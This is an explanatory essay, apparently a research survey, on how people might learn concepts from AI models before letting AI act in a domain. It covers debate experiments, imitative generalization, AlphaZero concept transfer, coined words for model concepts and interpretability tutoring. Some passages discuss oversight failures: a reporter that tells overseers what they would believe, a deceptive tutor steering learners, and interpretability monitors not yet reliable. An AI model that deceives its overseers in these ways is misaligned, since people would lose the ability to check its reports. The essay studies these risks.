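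A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the AI system AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence of molecules. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more to train. Biologists might then come to rely on networks without understanding anything about them except that their predictions were good.

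This story is plausible but unproven. Christiano and colleagues concede that it would fail if someone could argue convincingly that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take it seriously. Most theoretical work on debate assumes that AI surpasses people in raw computation, whereas Lechner, Pathak and colleagues think AI's advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that it has learned and people haven't. They suggest that AlphaFold works because it has learned something about the kinds of protein that nature produces, since no computer is likely to solve every possible folding problem. If they are right, checking an AI's reasoning more carefully won't close the gap unless people also learn those facts.

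### Experiments on assisted judgment

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate between AI advisers helps people judge factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 participants, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, judged claims before and after hearing from AI. In some sessions two advisers argued opposite sides, and in others a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with the single adviser. Participants with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions and 22.9 per cent of single-adviser sessions.

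*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics closer to the ones that matter for staged learning. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, including mirror life (organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who judged the claim under debate, but stayed at about 50 per cent among those who heard a single adviser. The improvement is real, but guessing between the two options would average 50 per cent, and people who had read a debate still got more than four answers in ten wrong.

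One version came closer to testing whether people had learned anything. Participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues nonetheless take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

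When Carro and colleagues combined people's individual votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Debate did not reliably help weaker AI models judge. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

The results for splitting up questions, as amplification requires, are also mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided questions it was unsure about into subtasks and passed the most doubtful ones to people. This raised human accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that require searching, but made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues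 suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about and missed whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. If so, when an assistant divides up a question like "is this plan safe?", the subtasks might not address whether the plan is safe.

More worryingly, a larger study found that people did worse with AI help on the questions the AI got wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans. Groups of three people working without help were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they could see three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, this fell to 20.6 per cent. When Gemini split the task into parts for them, they were right on 21.8 per cent of the questions Gemini got wrong, down from 36.2 per cent without help.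 Overall accuracy rose slightly with Gemini's help, because people agreed with it more often when it was right. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of the help.

If AI teaching has the same effect, people will learn the AI's mistakes along with its knowledge. Separate groups who consult the same assistant might then agree because they share its errors, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they understand the domain. AI critics can help people find flaws, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the critics sometimes invent flaws.

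Human errors can also spread back to the AI. Lechner and colleagues model debaters that learn the truth only from a judge's verdicts. For any fixed number d greater than one, they construct a problem on which the best non-random learner makes at most d mistakes when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least a constant times d × k mistakes. By contrast, when learners see the labels directly, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes in the long run. Wrong verdicts may cause fewer mistakes on ordinary problems than on these specially constructed ones. But if people judge four debates in ten wrongly, it would be risky to train assistants on their individual verdicts.

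The researchers already knew the answer to every question in these human experiments, so the experiments test whether AI can help people find answers withheld from them. No participant had to learn a concept that would give an answer to a question that previously had none.

### Searching for better beliefs

Gradient descent is so efficient that people might want to use something like it to improve their own beliefs. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. A computer searches through possible changes to what people believe, looking for one that they find plausible and that would help them predict the data. It gives each proposed change z the score

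log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is the human prior, which measures how plausible people find the change before they see the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person who had adopted z would assign to the actual outcome yᵢ in situation xᵢ. The sum runs over all the data.

Suppose ten guests attend a party. Five drink from a cup that a sick guest has used, and only those five fall ill. The overseers, who believe in miasma, consider three hypotheses. The first is that bad air gave every guest an even chance of falling ill. The second is that something passes from person to person on a shared cup. The third is a long formula that uses each guest's height, birthday and seat number, and its terms correspond to nothing the overseers recognise.

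| Belief | Human prior | Probability given to each actual outcome | Log prior | Sum of log-likelihoods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad air | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.11 | −6.93 | −7.04 |
| Shared cup | 0.05 | 0.9 | −3.00 | −1.05 | −4.05 |
| Strange formula | 0.000001 | 0.99 | −13.82 | −0.10 | −13.92 |

The shared cup has the best score, the one closest to zero. The overseers thought it unlikely at first, but it predicts the illnesses much better than bad air does. After only four guests, bad air would still have scored better, at −2.88 compared with −3.42 for the shared cup. The formula fits the data best but scores worse than the shared cup because people find it absurd.

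People can't rate billions of proposals, so developers would train one model to predict how plausible people would find a change and another to predict how they would use it. As the search continues, developers would keep asking people about the current best proposals to keep the models accurate. People would then use the winning proposal to judge new cases, and an AI could learn to imitate their judgments.

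This method is attractive because people decide how to generalize. If every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow, a network may learn that a white background means "husky". A person would find it far more plausible that the word means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and would recognise a husky on grass.

The proposal z could be text, but some knowledge is hard to put into words. A blind person identifying dogs from written instructions would need to calculate edges and shapes from a list of pixels. It would be much easier to give her a network with labelled parts, such as "this part detects floppy ears". However, someone could attach the label "husky" to the part that detects snow, and the labelled network would predict the training photographs equally well. People would have to notice that ears and fur had no effect on the result.

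Researchers tried a simpler version of this search in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), where they looked for a model that both fits the data and is easy for people to interpret. Because user studies are expensive compared with computation, they first collected many different models that fit well, and only then ran studies to find out which ones people could use. Applying the idea to everything a powerful AI knows would be far harder, and Christiano and colleagues consider imitative generalization even more speculative than debate and amplification.

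### When the best model drops familiar concepts

In their counterexample, they again assume that the method works as intended. They hope people will learn about transistors from the search while their concepts of "diamond" and "robber" stay unchanged. But the score depends only on plausibility and on how well people predict the data, which is the video in the vault example. In the worst case, the highest-scoring change removes both concepts, and people can no longer label a scene as a theft.

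The search might also keep the words but change their meanings. Suppose "diamond" comes to stand for whatever makes the camera show a diamond. If a thief hides the theft with a screen, people who have adopted the new meaning will sincerely say the diamond is in the vault, and the reporter will learn from their answer. Christiano and colleagues consider this as bad as losing the concept, and worse if people don't notice the change.

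The human prior offers some protection, but that protection weakens as data accumulates. In the party example, the formula starts with a heavy penalty for being absurd but gains a little on the shared-cup belief with every guest. If both beliefs keep predicting as well as they did for the first ten guests, the formula overtakes the shared-cup belief at the 114th. The penalty stays the same size however much data there is, and a powerful AI may learn from billions of examples.

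Evidence suggests that a network can predict well without the concepts people would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, its predictions were poor, and the law of gravity they implied was nonsensical and changed with the sample of data. Someone trying to learn from this network what pulls a planet towards its sun would get no sensible answer.

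Other evidence is more encouraging. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) compares image-recognition models with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. The more accurate models were more similar to each other and to the human visual cortex. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on distorted images and found that none matched human errors nearly as closely as people match each other's. So better models may often retain familiar concepts, though probably not all of them and not in quite the form people know.

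### Understanding a finished model

Christiano and colleagues partly answer their own counterexamples. Even if science could never have discovered the predictor's model with reasonable effort, people already have the model and can study it as it runs. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the rules from inside the universe might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code and video side by side, people might see within a few years which parts of the code correspond to familiar things, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it.

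Research on protein folding gives this reply some support. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied three models that predict protein shapes, including a reimplementation of AlphaFold2. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed a protein with one shape, such as a hairpin, copied that activity into its processing of a protein with another shape, such as a helix, and checked whether the predicted shape changed. All three models first represented chemical properties such as electric charge and later built a map of distances between parts of the protein. When they gave two neighbouring helices opposite charges inside the model, it often predicted a hairpin, much as a chemist might expect from the attraction between them.

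*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) goes further and describes one of these models' processing as a network of named concepts. Known biochemistry supports about 73 per cent of the links between them. So researchers have begun to explain models they first valued only for their predictions, and have found familiar concepts inside. But biochemists already knew to look for charge and distance. Finding a concept that people lack and teaching it to them is harder, though researchers have tried it with chess players.

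The reply is also incomplete, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, because they can't yet describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive. If the explanation of a model is more complicated than the model itself, people may find whatever structure they are looking for, even if it isn't there. If they let a computer search for an explanation that satisfies them, it may produce one that merely matches what they would believe, which is the human simulator problem again.

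### Accepting delay or partial coverage

The counterexamples defeat methods that must work for every possible predictor and add almost no overhead. Staged learning doesn't have to meet that standard, because it keeps AI from acting in a domain until people understand it, and it can leave some domains closed to AI.

This makes the argument about cost much less damaging. If explaining the brain machines takes ten times as much computation as designing them, people can pay for the extra computation or wait until it is cheaper. While they wait, they lose the benefits of the machines and a rival may get ahead, but no patient is harmed by a machine that nobody understands. The argument remains decisive only where the cost is so high that people would never pay it, or where they can't stop others from going first.

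People also don't need to learn everything the AI knows. To decide about the mirrored dog, they need some chemistry but not a complete theory of its brain. It can be hard to tell what they can skip, since the owner had no idea that he needed to learn about chirality. A sensible check would be to compare the AI's predictions with those people make using their new understanding. If the AI predicts much better, it probably knows something important that they haven't learned. But equal accuracy wouldn't prove that they had learned enough. If a thief skillfully tampers with the camera, a person who suspects nothing and an AI that knows about the theft will both predict that the camera will show a diamond.

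Extra time helps less with the loss of familiar concepts, because a longer search may find even stranger models that predict even better. People could instead allow only changes that let them still answer their old questions in clear cases, and accept less accurate predictions. That might mean keeping some domains closed permanently. The outlook is better where the AI's concepts differ from human ones in a tidy physical way, as atoms do from solid objects. Christiano and colleagues think science would do unusually well there, partly because scientists would keep track of how the new concepts relate to the old.

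Some domains may be too large for any person to learn. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system learnable for an observer if seeing more of its past output always helps the observer predict its later output. People have learned from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and improved their results against it, although it kept finding new ways to beat them. But memory limits how much a person can learn. A reader who works through ever harder articles on mathematics will eventually forget what a derivative is, and then won't be able to follow an article on the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues argue that a system that keeps discovering things should help its human observers keep up, because otherwise they can't give it informed guidance.

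Assistants could hold the knowledge that people can't and answer questions as they come up. This may be enough for questions that already have answers, such as whether a machine will overheat. It is less clear that it would help with a question such as "is this patient still the same person?" If a doctor can only repeat what her assistant tells her, her own concept of a person hasn't changed, and the question is as unsettled for her as before.

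## Teaching people concepts found inside AI models

If the assistant's network contains a useful concept that the doctor lacks, she would do better to learn it and apply it herself. Somebody would first have to find the concept inside the network, check that it is new and worth knowing, and work out how to teach it.

People proposed this before they had good methods for it. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described an idea he credited to Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Developers would train a network to make predictions but never let it act. People would study the network to learn what it had picked up about the world, and use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves. The idea became known as microscope AI, because the network serves only as an instrument to learn from. For example, surgeons might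 study a network trained on recordings of living brains and design their own treatments from what they learn.

This is close to the learning step of staged learning, but users of a microscope never go on to let AI act in the domain, so they get only the benefits they can produce themselves. A company that can already build a capable agent will be tempted to use the agent. The advantage is that the network doesn't choose what to tell people, so it is harder for the network to mislead them. The best-known attempt to learn from a network in this way used chess.

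### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses both to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network's internal activity, although it was never trained on human games. That made it reasonable to ask whether the network also contained concepts that people didn't have.

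Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find such concepts and teach them to grandmasters. They published a revised account in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out irrelevant detail, and represent it as a direction in the network's activity.

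When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. A concept is represented by a direction, which is another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

To find a direction without knowing in advance what it means, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a v that satisfies

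v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from the rejected one. If a layer had only three numbers, they might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the preferred line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) on the rejected line. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so it meets the condition. Many directions usually do, and the method favours those in which most entries are zero, to keep the concept simple.

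The researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves, which makes it less likely that the direction reflects a coincidence. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it might have chosen between those arbitrarily.

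A direction can meet all these conditions and still be useless to a human player, so the researchers filtered the candidates in two ways. One was to test whether the concept could be taught to another AI that didn't know it. They showed it positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it got better at similar ones. Positions chosen with a random direction produced no such improvement.

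The researchers tested whether the concepts were new by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran positions from both through the network. In two of the late layers, the activations for AlphaZero's positions varied in more independent directions than those for the human positions, so the researchers looked for concepts there. They kept a concept only if it contained information specific to AlphaZero's games. This is reasonable evidence of novelty, though a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in grandmaster games.

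In one of Schut and colleagues' examples, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers say the concept is hard to name without oversimplifying it, but they roughly describe it as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board.

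All four grandmasters who took part had won world titles of some kind. They first solved puzzles without help to set a baseline. Then they studied puzzles with AlphaZero's moves shown, and finally they tried new puzzles that called for the same concepts. The researchers counted how often each player found AlphaZero's move. All four did better after the teaching, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The 2025 account says the results "suggest" an improvement, and that cautious wording seems right.

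With four players, luck is hard to rule out. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in sixteen. The study also had no control group of players who spent the same time on puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters may have warmed up, or the later puzzles may have been easier for them. The players may also have noticed that the obvious attacking move kept turning out to be wrong and started to avoid it. That would raise their scores even if they had learned nothing about manoeuvres that span the board. A better experiment would give some players AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about unrelated concepts and see whether they improved as much.

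Still, grandmasters have practised chess for most of their lives, so a little more practice is unlikely to improve their play much. This makes it more plausible that they learned something from AlphaZero. Their expertise also limits how far the result extends to other people. Schut and colleagues chose champions because the new concepts were likely to be just beyond what they could already do. A club player shown the same queen move might learn only that AlphaZero would play it. In a domain such as rebuilt brains, perhaps only a few specialists could learn the concepts directly, and patients would have to trust those specialists.

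Chess is also an easier problem than the one staged learning has to solve. The rules settle who has won, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, whether or not anyone knows which. The question "Does moving the queen to c1 keep White's advantage?" had a right answer before AlphaZero existed. The grandmasters learned patterns that helped them find such answers, but they didn't gain answers to questions that previously had none. The study therefore supports the claim that experts can learn from a network's internal activity, but it doesn't show whether such learning would help anyone decide if a patient with a rebuilt brain is still the same person.

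The fixed rules of chess also let people check the teacher. The researchers scored players by their agreement with AlphaZero, which would reward them for copying its mistakes. This isn't a serious worry in chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person and anybody who doubts a move can play the position out. But if surgeons learned a concept of personal survival from a network and then agreed with the network about every patient, their agreement might show only that they had learned the network's concept.

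*Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a short post about the study, connects it with the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Researchers have used similar comparisons between paired examples to find directions in language models that correlate with truth. One of them, Collin Burns, has argued that such methods should keep working on superhuman systems in the average case. Christiano and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the worst case, which the chess study does not provide. People learning a domain don't need that guarantee, since they can discard a concept that fails its tests and try another.

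### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and didn't need a name for what they had learned, but people who want to ask questions about a domain, write rules for it or argue about a case in court will need words for its concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems have different concepts and should develop new words for the ones they don't share.

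Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for a model's concepts, partly because a short word is easier to use than a paragraph of explanation and can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also discourages people from assuming that they already understand the concept. When researchers found a part of a network that responded to positive and negative reviews, they called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the network's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

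One could object that people can describe any concept in the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but think the descriptions would often be too long to be practical. Chirality gives some support to both views. A teacher can explain it to the dog's owner with a pair of gloves, and once he understands it, he can use the word instead of repeating the explanation.

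Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of creating such words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers give the model a made-up word with its own embedding. They add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the gap, and pair each question with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new word's embedding, so that the word makes the model more likely to give answers that show the concept.

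They tried seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, using 2,100 training examples for each. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples the new word closed:

(result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of this gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. The average over all seven concepts was 92 per cent. The weakest result was for long answers, at 36 per cent.

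The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant. It could often describe them, even though its training had included no definitions. For example, it described the word for deliberately wrong answers as meaning answers with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful" content. Because a model can easily invent an explanation, the researchers tested each description by putting it into a request in place of the new word. An accurate description should produce the same kind of answer as the word. They tested both single-word synonyms and longer descriptions this way. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, had compiled the longer descriptions from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire.

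| Concept | Gap closed by the new word | By a longer description | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions did almost as well as the new words, so Gemma's account of a word often captures much of the word's effect. Figures above 100 per cent mean the answers went further than the training examples.

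But a description can pass this test without meaning much to a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". When they asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models associate "lack" with brevity, a connection English speakers would be unlikely to guess. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

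So the check shows that models respond to a description, but the main experiments didn't test people in an equivalent way. Researchers could easily do this by giving someone the description of a new word, showing her pairs of answers she hasn't seen, and asking which answer in each pair the word produced. If she does no better than chance, she doesn't yet have the concept, even if the description sounds sensible. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim warn that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

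Most of the seven concepts were also human ones, since the researchers already knew what they meant by a short or flattering answer. They came closer to a machine's own concept in a further experiment, where they trained a word for answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Requests to Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the word, and 28 per cent with five examples instead. People can now use the word to ask for such answers, but they still can't tell which of two answers Gemini would rate as more probable.

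That would be a problem for staged learning. Suppose a network sorts rebuilt brains into two groups and researchers name one group "stable". The question "is this patient stable?" now has an answer, because how the network sorts brains determines what the word means. But if doctors can't say what stable patients have in common or why it should matter to the patients, the new question is a poor replacement for "is she still the same person?" The term "genetic mother" was useful partly because people could apply it themselves and see how it related to what they already cared about in a mother.

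### A tutor that adapts to the learner

A good teacher would notice that the doctor had learned the word without understanding the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should take on this teaching role. In agentic interpretability, a model tracks what a person knows and where she is confused, and uses this over a long conversation to help her understand the model better. When it detects a gap in her knowledge, it can offer a clarification or suggest a topic without being asked.

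Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. A tutor can find such tasks only if it knows what the learner can already do. In their imagined example, a version of AlphaZero that can converse teaches a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The tutor names a new concept, sets puzzles at the right level and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters in the real study could watch AlphaZero's moves but couldn't ask about them.

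Having a model teach people through conversation is more ambitious than using it as a microscope, and it gives up the microscope's main safety advantage. A tutor that knows how a learner thinks could also steer the learner. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive, and they recommend inspecting the network directly where the stakes are high. They want to catch up in understanding models now, while most are fairly cooperative.

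They also suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers could alter part of a network while they talk to it, as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery, and compare its explanations with what they see inside. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence that the researchers were changing as it spoke. This might catch some lies, but only where the researchers already understand the network well enough to interpret the evidence.

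It would also be hard to test whether the tutoring works. Learners have different backgrounds and the model adapts to each of them, so every conversation goes differently, and researchers would struggle to repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for human learners to some extent. This calls for caution, because a tutor that practises on other models might develop explanations that work well on them but mean nothing to a person. Schut and colleagues also tried their concepts on an AI student first, but they then tested them on grandmasters.

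This kind of tutoring poses a particular problem for staged learning, because a hundred doctors who each take a private course on rebuilt brains may come away with a hundred slightly different concepts under one name. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end of a conversation, which people could share and criticise. Doctors could compare their summaries and try each other's test cases, and would probably learn a good deal from their disagreements.

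### How much people can read out of a model

All these methods depend on how well people can see what a network has learned. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved most of its effort to safety work that could prove useful within six to eighteen months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

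Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems with measurable results. Both teams changed for practical reasons, so this doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. But people who hope to learn everything a network knows can't count on either team to make that its priority.

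Some researchers are more optimistic. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it studied in a language model. Cammarata, who started that project, now estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had grown step by step from one idea to a neighbouring one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on where he draws the line between one job and two. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that researchers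 can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

If this is right, it is very good news for monitoring, but less so for learning new concepts. A neuron that researchers can describe in a few words probably responds to something people already have words for. Anything new might lie in the few per cent of neurons that nobody can explain, or in how thousands of ordinary neurons work together. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system, but that the map alone hasn't given them a meaningful understanding of how the system works.

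Translation into text has a related limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewarded explanations for letting another model rebuild the original activity, but didn't explicitly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret. The explanations still read plausibly and became more informative during training. But the models that write and read them both start as copies of the model under study, so they could come to rely on associations like the one between "lack" and brevity. Someone who learned a concept from such a text would need to test it on new cases before trusting it.

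Other tools read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the result preliminary. Such tools are becoming more important because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A student who reads only what the model writes may therefore miss a step she could have learned from.

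Translation tools that use one language model to explain another also change what it means to use AI as an instrument, because people again depend on an AI's choice of words. In the chess study, grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves on a board, without a language model to interpret them. People using a translation tool have two networks to worry about, though they can compare the explanation with the activity it is supposed to describe.

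In the sciences, people can also check what they learn against the world. When researchers changed electric charges inside a protein-folding model, they tested their understanding of the model. To test whether the model was right about proteins, a laboratory could make a protein with the altered charges and see how it folds. If a network yields a concept that biologists have never used, they can teach it to people who haven't seen the network's answers, have them predict the results of new experiments, and then run the experiments. If the predictions are accurate, biologists have good reason to use the concept, even if the network that supplied it was unreliable. But these experiments can't settle whether a patient who has the property the concept describes should still count as alive, because that also depends on why people want to know.

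## Deciding that people have learned enough, and opening the domain

A regulator who must decide whether AI may start work on living brains can't settle the matter with one experiment, because part of what people had to learn is what their own questions mean there. She could ask the doctors whether they feel ready, but people judge this badly. She would do better to give them tests they can fail. Christiano and colleagues don't propose any, but four checks follow from what the learning is meant to achieve:

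1. Groups that learned the domain separately give the same answers about cases that none of them has met.
2. The groups correctly predict outcomes they haven't seen.
3. Cases that were clear before the learning keep their answers.
4. Where the groups still disagree, they can trace the disagreement to a fact that nobody has found or to a choice that nobody has made.

### Two groups and a hundred patients

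Suppose doctors in Leeds and Osaka take different courses on brain machines, with a test before and after. In each test, both groups judge the same 100 patients, whom neither group has met, by answering "Does this patient make her own decisions?" The second test uses 100 new patients, so nobody can pass it by remembering the first. The Leeds doctors answer "yes" for exactly half the patients each time.

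| | Before the courses | After the courses |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups answer "yes" | 28 | 47 |
| Only Leeds answers "yes" | 22 | 3 |
| Only Osaka answers "yes" | 23 | 4 |
| Both groups answer "no" | 27 | 46 |
| Agreement | 55% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Two groups that merely guess will still agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the groups agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Since Leeds answers "yes" half the time, luck would make Osaka agree with it in half the cases, however often Osaka answers "yes". Kappa is therefore (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10 before the courses and (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86 after them. Zero means no better than luck, and one means perfect agreement. With only 100 patients, a kappa of 0.10 could easily be luck, but the later figure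 very probably lies between 0.76 and 0.96.

The organisers could also get a high agreement rate by choosing easy patients. If both groups answered "yes" 95 per cent of the time, they would agree by chance in 90.5 per cent of cases, and 93 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.26. It would be sensible to let someone who expects the groups to fail choose the cases.

But even a high kappa on hard cases doesn't show that the doctors are right. Suppose both courses taught that a decision is the patient's own if a certain signal appears in her frontal lobe first. In 20 of the 100 patients, the machine makes the decision and then produces the signal itself. Both groups answer "yes" for all 20, so they are wrong about a fifth of the patients. Kappa is still 0.86, because it measures only how well the two groups agree. Separate courses protect against this only if their mistakes are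 independent, which is unlikely if both relied on the same AI tutor.

Asking the doctors for predictions might expose the error. If a patient makes her own decisions, a bad experience should change them, so the doctors could predict which patients will stop ordering fish after a meal that made them ill. When the 20 patients go on ordering fish, both groups learn that the signal doesn't mean what they thought. Some of these tests need a reporter that people can trust, because perhaps only an AI can observe what the machines did. And some questions have answers that don't lead to any prediction. Two doctors could agree about everything a patient will ever do or say and still disagree about whether she is the same person as before.

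The organisers should write down a set of clear cases before the courses and ask the doctors about them again afterwards, to check whether the doctors still mean the same thing by a word. A healthy adult choosing her lunch clearly makes her own decisions, and a patient under general anaesthetic clearly doesn't. If the doctors now hesitate over the healthy adult, they may be answering a different question from before. A changed answer can also be harmless, as when chemists stopped calling platinum gold. But the doctors should be able to name the discovery that changed their answer, and people who haven't taken the course should find that discovery a good reason for the change. For instance, learning about chirality changes an owner's verdict on a mirror-imaged dog but not on ordinary dogs.

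After the courses, the Leeds and Osaka groups still disagree about seven patients, so they discuss what would change their minds about each one. For five patients, both groups want to know whether the machine would have overruled the patient if she had chosen differently, which an engineer can test. No test would settle the other two cases, in which the machine suggested a decision and the patient later approved of it. The Leeds group counts this as the patient's own decision, but the Osaka group doesn't. Somebody has to choose between these views, and patients and legislators have at least as good a claim to do so as doctors. If the organisers kept teaching until the groups agreed on every case (a kappa of one), they would be making that choice without telling anybody.

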